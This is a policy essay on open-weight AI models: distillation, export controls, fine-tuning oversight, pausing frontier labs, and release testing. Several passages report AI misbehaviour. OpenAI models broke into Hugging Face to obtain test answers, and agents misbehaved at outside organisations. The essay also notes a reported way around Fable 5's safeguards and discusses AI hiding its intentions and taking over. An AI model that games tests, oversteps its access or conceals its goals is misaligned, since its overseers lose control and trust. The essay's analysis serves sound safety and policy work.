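Chinese officials reportedly told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. They have a point, since American developers also use it to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. This practice seems to be widespread in China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements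 and government documents. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Amodei says in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American ones but can't help them draw level or pull ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but Epoch AI reaches a similar view.

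According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation can make up for some of that difference. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the Qwen models reached scores on a mathematics test that would otherwise have taken at least hundreds of times more pretraining. On GPQA, a general science test, their scores would have taken only several times more. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation makes up for having several times less computing but not ten times less, though it calls the evidence patchy.

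A rough calculation shows what a severalfold saving would do to the capability lag. Let G be the leading developers' advantage in computing, e the factor by which distillation stretches the follower's computing, and g the yearly growth in the leaders' effective computing, which includes better methods as well as more chips. The follower's lag in months is then

L = 12 × log(G/e) / log(g).

If G is 10 and the leaders' effective computing grows tenfold each year, a follower that doesn't use distillation (e = 1) is 12 months behind. The lag falls to 8.4 months if distillation doubles the value of the follower's computing, and to 4.8 months if distillation quadruples it. The measured lag in hacking is about four to eight months, which would be consistent with a two- to fourfold saving in computing. However, the growth rate is an assumption, and some of the saving could come from copying published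 methods.

Z.ai's troubles are better evidence that distillation matters, though the report of them also comes from a single unnamed source. The source told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If that is right, blocking distillation makes chip controls more effective, because it removes a way for developers to do without the chips.

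It will not work as well against misuse by smaller groups. Epoch AI notes that distillation saves far more when someone wants only a narrow skill, which is usually all an attacker wants. Such a group needs fewer answers from the teacher, so its requests are harder to pick out among those of millions of customers. It can also use an open-weight model as the teacher, in which case no company sees the requests. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Training the imaginary model on that many tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one 5,000th of the compute used to pretrain it.

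The student model's size limits how much of the teacher's ability distillation can transfer. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On the mathematics test, the smallest model scored 83.9% against R1's 97.3%, so a small model can look much closer to its teacher than it is. Distillation also doesn't replace RL for long tasks in varied environments, where a model has to learn from its own mistakes.

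### More capability from less computing

Even without a teacher model, developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the chip shortage in this way, citing DeepSeek as its example.

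Controls on computing might slow such inventions, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. To check this, Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the experiments in each original paper used. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the improvements needed a negligible amount, because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100s, or to the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in China.

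The study probably underestimates how much computing invention takes. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and showing that an idea works in a large model often takes far more computing than the original paper used. Epoch AI finds that even companies short of chips spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. The computing used in experiments behind the more demanding improvements has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical improvement of this kind would take around 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a strict cap would then start to matter. But researchers under a cap would use their computing more carefully, which Barnett's method can't capture.

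Epoch AI gives a different reason to doubt that efficiency improvements will let developers with few chips catch up. Leading companies can use the same improvements, so if everyone becomes three times as efficient, a tenfold advantage is still tenfold. This is a good argument about who will have the best model, and it explains why export controls can preserve an American lead. But it offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if much better ones exist.

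Computing costs therefore offer less protection over time against any fixed level of ability. Barnett also estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year. Combined with the threefold gain in efficiency, that makes training 3.9 times cheaper each year, or about 900 times cheaper after five years. The $30 million pretraining run would then cost about $33,000. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a similar forecast of a thousandfold fall from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The trend may not last five years, and these figures cover only the final run, not staff, data or experiments. But to keep covering the same abilities as efficiency improves, a legal threshold would have to fall threefold each year. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ after three years, and would by then cover many more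 companies.

Just Security accepts that export controls may gain some time, but considers them unlikely to succeed when people all over the world are publishing and adapting open-weight models. The extra time helps against misuse only to the extent that defenders use it.

### Training across scattered machines

Regulators can count chips most easily when thousands of them are in one building. Ordinary training needs that arrangement because the chips exchange results after every step. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces the traffic between sites enough for an ordinary internet connection to carry it. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of what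 the imaginary model would take.

RL is particularly easy to spread across machines in different places, because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone before sending back the text and its score. A group that wanted to hide a large RL run could rent a few chips from each of many suppliers, and no supplier would see anything unusual.

Decentralised training hides chips but doesn't reduce the number needed, and it usually uses them less efficiently, so it does little for a country that is short of chips. The November rule counts linked data centres as one if they share their work and data as a unified whole, so a company can't escape it just by dividing a cluster between two buildings. It is less clear how the rule would treat a loose network of unrelated suppliers. Harmful fine-tuning has little need for decentralised training, because the job is small enough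 to do in one place without attracting attention.

### Watching the fine-tuning services

Someone who doesn't want to manage chips can pay a service such as Tinker or OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to do the training. These services are among the few places where another party could see harmful training while it happens. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You can't export control the future* argues more broadly that policymakers concentrate too much on denying chips to rivals and too little on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, which apply where AI systems are used.

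A fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, test a scoring rule, and compare how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after the job. The comparison is probably the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful data. It would still raise many false alarms, since harmless training can weaken refusals too. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are malicious, and its check flags 90% of the malicious jobs and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 malicious jobs and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. The company could review 1,000 jobs a month by hand, but it couldn't cut off every customer it flagged.

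Training that adds skill is harder to spot than training that removes refusals. A job that teaches a model to find software flaws looks the same whether the customer is a security company or a gang, and the chemistry experiment showed that training on harmless answers can also teach dangerous skills. A service would therefore have to know who its customer is. It could also keep the trained weights on its own machines and offer access only through an interface, as OpenAI does. It could then monitor what the model does and withdraw it. This would remove most of the advantages of open weights for an attacker, but also for a hospital that wants to keep its records private.

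Anyone a careful fine-tuning service turns away can use a careless one or rent chips and run the training themselves. A company that rents out chips sees the payment, the number of machines and how long they run, but it can't tell whether a customer is using eight chips to fine-tune a hacking model or a shopping assistant unless it inspects the customer's work, which many honest customers would refuse. Checks at fine-tuning services therefore mainly stop people who can't set up the training themselves, and coding agents are making that group smaller.

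## Whether restraining the leading developers would reduce the risk

Besides limiting computing power, governments could restrain the leading developers by holding back their releases or slowing their research. The US government held back releases in 2026, and more than a thousand employees of these companies asked it to prepare ways of slowing research. Whether either would help depends largely on how fast developers of open-weight models would advance if the leaders stopped.

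### The June directive

An export control directive issued on June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic left its less powerful models running, and access to the other two returned after several weeks, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

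The government's letter did not explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. By its account, the demonstration turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but if that account is right, the directive withheld very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

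OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later, when it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval of a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that such steps amount to licensing without a law behind it, and that a president could use this power to punish companies or favour friends.

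The suspension cut defenders off from Fable 5 for several weeks but did not affect anyone attacking with an open-weight model. It also kept Fable 5 from developers who wanted to distil it, but it was probably too short to slow them much.

### A review that leaves out open weights

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. A company can give the government up to 30 days to test a model before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

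The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption for open-weight models made by American companies. The framework was still secret in mid-October and its coverage was unclear, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

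The two versions of the exemption have much the same effect on Chinese models, because a voluntary American review can't compel a Chinese developer to take part. The US government can still test a Chinese model, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but it can't delay the release.

Developers can monitor a closed model and shut it off, but they can't do either with an open-weight one. This weakens one defense of the exemption, which is that open-weight models trail closed ones, so officials will already have seen any given ability in a closed model. In August, the month the administration finished its framework, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Mythos Preview's hacking ability had prompted the review. Just Security points out that a voluntary system can't bind an unwilling developer. If even one such developer releases a model's weights, anyone can get the model.

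### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

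The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early count in which the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

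In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders reminded the companies that they had promised to stop if they couldn't make their models safe.

The letter does not mention open weights. OpenAI supported both this letter and the industry statement in favour of open weights, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, according to Tim Scott (2026). A company can support both without contradiction if it wants current models to circulate freely but future ones to arrive more slowly. However, it then has to explain what happens when an open-weight developer reaches the level at which the leading developers have paused.

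Few critics have pressed this point. The AI Daily Brief lists complaints of regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling and naivety about China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter too soft. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, comes closest, though he doesn't attack the letter. He complains that the safety debate has paid little attention to open-weight models, says most of the capable ones are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones.

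### A twelve-month pause

Whether a pause by the leading developers would reduce the risk depends heavily on the developers behind them. Suppose open-weight models trail the leading models by six months, and the leaders pause for twelve months, then resume at their previous pace.

If the followers depend wholly on the leaders, they can only copy what already exists, so they catch up six months into the pause and then stall. Once the leaders resume, the six-month lag returns, and open-weight models reach each new level of ability a year later than they would have without the pause.

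Followers who can advance at full speed on their own also catch up at month 6, but they keep advancing and are six months ahead of the paused developers when the pause ends. In this case, the pause delays nothing, and defenders no longer see new abilities in closed models first.

At half speed, the followers need twelve months to make six months' worth of progress, so they catch up just as the pause ends. The lag then gradually returns to six months as the leaders move ahead again.

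The table follows one ability, which the leaders would have reached three months after the pause began if they had kept going.

| Case | Leaders reach it | Open weights reach it | Delay to open weights | Preparation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 3 | Month 9 | None | 6 months |
| Followers wholly dependent | Month 15 | Month 21 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Followers at half speed | Month 15 | Month 18 | 9 months | 3 months |
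| Followers at full speed | Month 15 | Month 9 | None | None; open weights are 6 months ahead |

At best, the pause postpones the next ability and gives defenders time to deal with the dangers they already know about. It doesn't lengthen the preparation window for that ability. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software would benefit if it used the pause to do so.

The half-speed case may overstate the benefit of the pause, because it assumes that copying is as slow as inventing. Followers might catch up with the leaders in six months by copying and only then drop to half speed, which would put them three months ahead when the pause ended.

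The model also assumes that a follower who takes the lead will keep publishing weights, which is far from certain. A company with the best AI model could earn a great deal by selling access to it instead. In China, the decision would also depend on the government's attitude. The newsletter Interconnects infers from Beijing's support for open releases that officials don't yet see serious risk in current models, and expects them to step in if that changes.

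### How much the followers depend on the leaders

Several rough estimates suggest that Chinese AI progress would continue at about half its normal speed if American companies halted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a halt, because so much Chinese progress relies on distilling American models and using American methods. That implies a third to two-thirds of normal speed.

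Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can't usefully run everything in parallel, he estimates that this advantage makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The Chinese company would then advance at 53% of the American pace.

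Growth rates give a similar answer. Suppose the leaders' effective computing grows tenfold a year, of which a factor of three comes from better methods and the remaining 3.3 from more computing. Followers who added computing at the same rate but got no new methods would advance at

log(3.3) / log(10) ≈ 0.52

of the leaders' speed. They would presumably invent some methods of their own, while chip controls would hold back their computing. None of the three figures is a measurement, and they lean on similar assumptions about computing, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

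Some evidence also suggests that followers can do more alone. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that researchers in China now publish over 40% of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Paper counts are a poor guide to who makes the most important advances, but they make total dependence on the leaders hard to believe. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that releasing models openly helps Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite having fewer chips, because wide adoption leads to further improvements. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March.

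GLM-5.3 is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that open-weight developers can progress independently of the leading developers. Outsiders had little chance to distil the restricted Mythos Preview, yet within five months Z.ai nearly matched its ability to build exploits. However, Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, including Fable 5 during the weeks it was on sale. The report that better protection against distillation helped to delay GLM-5.5 also suggests real dependence on other developers' models.

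On balance, the middle case fits best, though followers are somewhat quicker in hacking, where a computer can score the training. Planning around exactly half would be a mistake.

A better measurement would have to separate what Chinese developers do themselves from what they get from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) include among the American contributions distillation, smuggled chips, bought training environments and espionage. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. The essay *America First*, which describes its own case for unilateral pacing as speculation, asks how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models.

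Researchers could estimate part of this by training two copies of the same base model, one with a closed model's outputs and one without. The experiment would not measure the effect of copied methods or stolen secrets. The recent crackdown on distillation might also serve as a test, since followers that depend on distillation should now fall further behind. But the November rule on remote access to chips took effect at about the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate.

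### Misuse

Criminals can keep using the weights that are already public, so restraining the leading developers reduces misuse only by delaying stronger open-weight models. If trailing developers advance at half speed, that benefit is moderate.

Against misuse, controlling who can use a new model looks more useful than stopping the research that produced it. If the leaders stop training better models but keep selling the ones they have, followers can keep distilling those until they catch up. If the leaders instead share a new model only with selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the defenders get time to prepare and followers can't distill it. *America First* makes the related point that slower public releases needn't mean equally slow progress inside the companies.

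In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander accepts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable but would rather not fight them now. He argues that politicians dislike paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. If criminals cause billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. Campaigners who demand a ban today would, in his view, use up their political influence and lose anyway. He would save that influence for preventing takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond.

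He makes the same argument about biological weapons, with more hesitation. Most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks an early attack that killed two people instead of one would cause enough panic to lead to controls.

Effectiveness would have to double about nine times to go from twofold to a thousandfold. If it doubled every six months, governments would have four and a half years after the first warning. If it doubled every month, they would have nine months, and attacks are so rare that the first one might come near the end of that period. Alexander calls this the best counterargument, though he expects AI to make attempts more frequent too, and thinks hacking alone will alarm people in time.

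The bigger gap in Alexander's argument is that a ban can stop the next release but can't recall the weights that made the first attack possible, or any stronger ones published while politicians were still arguing. Waiting for a small disaster before imposing a ban is reasonable if the models in circulation by then can cause only more small disasters. That is plausible for hacking, because defenders can repair software after an attack. In biology, a single successful attack could do enormous harm, and later training methods could make the same weights more capable. Alexander is probably right that a campaign for a general ban would fail at present, but that doesn't mean a developer should publish a model that has tested as dangerous in biology.

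### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can't stop. Many researchers expect the danger to grow sharply if AI begins to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. This process requires the best models and a lot of computing power for experiments, so the leading developers are likely to achieve it first.

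The first serious incidents have also come from the leading developers. The break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger OpenAI model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI's account, which Nolan summarises, the models were trying to get the answers to a test. Parrack adds that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A review before public release can easily miss such dangers, because the company is already running the model internally.

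Restraint therefore acts more directly on the source of this risk than it does on misuse. Open weights also matter less here, because a person without huge amounts of computing can use a published model but can't do much to improve on it. Alexander recalls that he once feared any leaked model would turn its owner into a leading developer. A large Chinese company could still improve on a published model, because it has both the weights and the chips.

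AI Futures Project, whose researchers forecast AI progress, has proposed several ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- The government could order a temporary pause by making companies spend all their computing on serving customers.
- It could instead require, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
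- It could let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- Outside assessors with access to each company could estimate its risk, and the government could set a maximum.

The researchers like the last option best in principle, but admit it depends on honest and competent assessors. Their main reason to try any of this without China is that an extra year would be very valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. In an example with made-up numbers, they suppose that racing carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful pacing could lower this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead. They confidently support aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate programming, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree among themselves about starting now.

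Their proposals are less suited to the problem of open weights. A company that must spend 70% of its computing on customers will keep its models widely available, including to distillers. Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably get a model before the company could use it for research. That would help society prepare for the model but also let followers distill it sooner. To reduce both risks, a government would have to combine slower research with much better protection against distillation.

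### Whether restraint gives the lead to China

The leading developers are only a few months ahead, and nobody can measure the lead accurately. If they paused, followers advancing at a steady fraction r of the leaders' earlier speed would close a lead of L months in L/r months. A four-month lead would last six months if followers moved at two-thirds of that speed, and an eight-month lead would last two years if they moved at one-third. A government wouldn't know which case applied until the pause was well under way, and it might be slow to let its companies restart. Followers under a government that Americans can't vote out could then reach dangerous abilities first and publish the weights.

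In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. This is less reassuring during a pause, because the leading models stop improving and a company with a third of the computing power can match them given enough time.

Parrack replies that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing, which a pause in research would leave intact. If China put half of its computing into research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for running models:

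(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

American companies could also accelerate again if China came too close. If they had lost their lead entirely, they would need about a year at twice the followers' speed to rebuild a six-month lead. Racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

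Theft weakens the case for racing. If Chinese spies can steal a model's weights soon after an American company trains it, racing mainly gives China a better model. AI Futures Project suggests that companies improve their security while they pace development, which might leave them with a larger lead.

This reply is fairly convincing for a short pause with close monitoring of Chinese progress, but much weaker for a long one. It also barely applies to misuse. Having nine times as many AI workers could help the United States defend itself against a rival state, but it won't protect a small company that doesn't use them.

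### Whether only an international limit can work

Those who think restraint must be international argue that even a successful national pause would end as soon as a rival got close. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the employees' argument as saying that no single company or country can slow things down alone. AI Futures Project largely agrees. It thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so, while an agreement with China could gain years and perhaps decades.

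Unlike national restraint, an agreement could cover the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so it would also help with misuse. In the pause model, it would stop the followers as well as the leaders. New open-weight models would then stay within the agreed limit, even if neither country banned publication.

An agreement would face large obstacles. Each government would need proof that the other wasn't training models in secret data centres, and AI Futures Project thinks this requires monitoring equipment that engineers still have to develop. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both sides would have idle chips they could use in a sudden race. *America First* cites the World Trade Organization as a warning of how badly agreements among many countries can work. A deal between two countries would be simpler, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter,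 thinks only the United States and China would need to take part at first. According to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), Trump and Xi planned to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

Others think companies should act without waiting for diplomacy. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond wants American companies to coordinate first, through an agreement that protects them from antitrust law, and to deal with China after they have solved the problem at home. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, goes further, saying that a single company should stop by itself because the danger is already high and its example would make it easier for others to follow. Zvi, who relays both arguments, isn't yet persuaded by Irving but is less sure than he was before the summer's incidents.

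The United States could restrain its own developers while negotiating with China. American officials who had already tested ways of checking their own companies' computing would have specific methods to propose. But the two countries would have to address published weights explicitly, because under a limit on training new models, anyone could still fine-tune the ones already published.

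## Policy options for open-weight models

Governments can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, try to limit what people do with the weights afterwards, or prepare society for misuse they can't prevent. American officials had to take these choices seriously in July 2026, when Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered several responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

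### The case for openness

Technology companies answered with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories point to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and expect open weights to spread the benefits of AI in a similar way. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save the most expensive models for problems that need them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples of uses that large companies have little reason to support, such as speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that helps East African farmers diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

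Open models should also lower prices, because they create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. Customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and don't get locked into one supplier.

The signatories argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability that they can study and adapt. They also argue that many outside teams will find more flaws in a model than its developer can alone. Closed models, they add, can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and a society that relies on a handful of them has a few single points of failure. A recent example at the time was the suspension of Fable 5 in June, which cut off every customer at once.

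The signatories ask policymakers to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models calls for targeted laws. Willison (2026) expresses surprise at their defence of distillation in *Open letters about AI development*.

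The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, made a similar case in August. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, argues that the law should judge organisations by how they use and govern an AI system, not by whether the underlying model has open weights. She also wants government buyers to stay neutral between open and closed models, and official guidance on checking a model's origin and whether anyone has tampered with it. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the group appealed to lawmakers again on December 2, stressing that companies across many industries benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower costs.

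The economic case is strong, and Amodei accepts most of it. The comparison with open-source software is weaker on security. A software company can send a repair to all its users, but Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope people adopt it. Open weights can also create single points of failure, because if many products rest on the same few open models, a flaw in one model can make all the products built on it fail together.

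### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei replies that broad access to a capability is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argues, giving the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

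If cases of a new disease double every five days and nothing slows the spread, 100 cases become more than 100 million in 100 days. Even a vaccine designed in a week would arrive too late for most people, because factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it.

Defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity than in biology. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws, and a browser maker that finds a flaw first can protect hundreds of millions of computers with one update. The letter's specific claims about defenders concern cybersecurity, so they don't apply to Amodei's point about biology. His scenario is also unproven, since the public evidence on AI and biological weapons consists mostly of written tests. He proposes to settle the question by testing models before release.

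Anthropic's critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accuse it of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei says a ban would have that effect but has never been his goal. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or software that free models make more valuable, but neither side's motives settle whether its claims about viruses are correct.

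### Tests before release

Amodei would make safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Evaluators would look for dangerous ability in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model acts against its developers' intentions. They would also have to fine-tune open-weight models for harm, because a serious attacker won't use them as released. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists such tests among its research priorities. Closed models also need these fine-tuning tests if their developers sell fine-tuning or if someone might steal the weights.

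The tests have to imitate several kinds of attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups that can match a developer's own staff. They stress that ordinary users benefit from the work of more skilled groups, who can republish a model without its safeguards. Evaluators who test only what ordinary users could do to a model themselves will therefore underestimate what those users can soon get from others.

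The pass mark should be stricter for open weights, because the developer can't add protection later. A simple rule would be to publish only if

F + m < T,

where F is the model's score after malicious fine-tuning, T is the score at which it becomes too dangerous, and m is a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. Suppose T is 60 and a model scores 45. It passes with a margin of 10 and fails with a margin of 20. The chemistry experiment suggests that the margin should be generous, since a newer teacher model got much more out of the same weights. Tse and colleagues would also have developers test again after a material change in training methods or tools. For weights that are already public, such a test can only give a warning.

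Mandatory tests would protect against anyone who depends on published weights, if a failed test blocks publication. They would do little about a state that trains its own models in secret. A test that realistically imitates a well-funded attacker could cost more than a million dollars, which a leading developer can easily afford but a university can't, so the exemption for weaker models matters.

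The biggest difficulty is jurisdiction, because an American law can't delay a Chinese release. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work. People also disagree about how much evidence a restriction should require. The industry letter supports protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The industry's standard is reasonable for hacking, where early attacks are likely to be limited, but in biology the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

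### Staged release

Many models will be neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone, where the risk stays acceptable even after someone modifies it. In the yellow zone, the developer could give access to vetted researchers first, offer the model only through an interface, or let approved users download it. The developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system, in which a developer has to show that a model is safe before opening it further.

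The argument for going slowly is that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Let q be the chance that a model is dangerous, d the chance that more testing would reveal it, H the harm that withholding the model would prevent, and b the benefit lost during the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × d × H > b.

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a month's delay has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm. Waiting would then avoid $50 million of expected harm, so the developer should wait if the delay costs the public $20 million in lost benefits. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence, but a small chance of a very large harm can justify a fairly expensive delay.

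While a model's weights stay private, both amateurs and funded groups have to use an interface that the developer can monitor, though a state might still steal the weights. Keeping weights private hurts users who need to hold them, such as a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere. Vetted access helps researchers more than it helps hospitals.

Staged release fails if each developer sets its own limits. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose six developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding its model. The chance that all six withhold their models is 26% (0.8⁶).

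GLM-5.3 nearly matched the restricted Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai released it in stages and took more care than the law required, but no one outside the company could have stopped the release.

### Bans on using or publishing models

Most American proposals for bans concern the use of Chinese models by American businesses and agencies. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warned that companies were coming to depend on these models as they once depended on Huawei's network equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The three companies the committees examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming-tool maker Anysphere, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

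The Department of Homeland Security has issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, find it unclear how the order treats models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs.

Rules of this kind may protect buyers from hidden flaws or a future price rise, but they don't protect anyone from attackers. Amodei argues that a ban on business use would miss bad actors because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The House committees' own example supports him. They cite reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting what companies such as Airbnb install would not have prevented such an attack.

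Bans on use also deprive businesses of a cheap alternative. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares such bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it argues raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese cars advanced abroad. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table".

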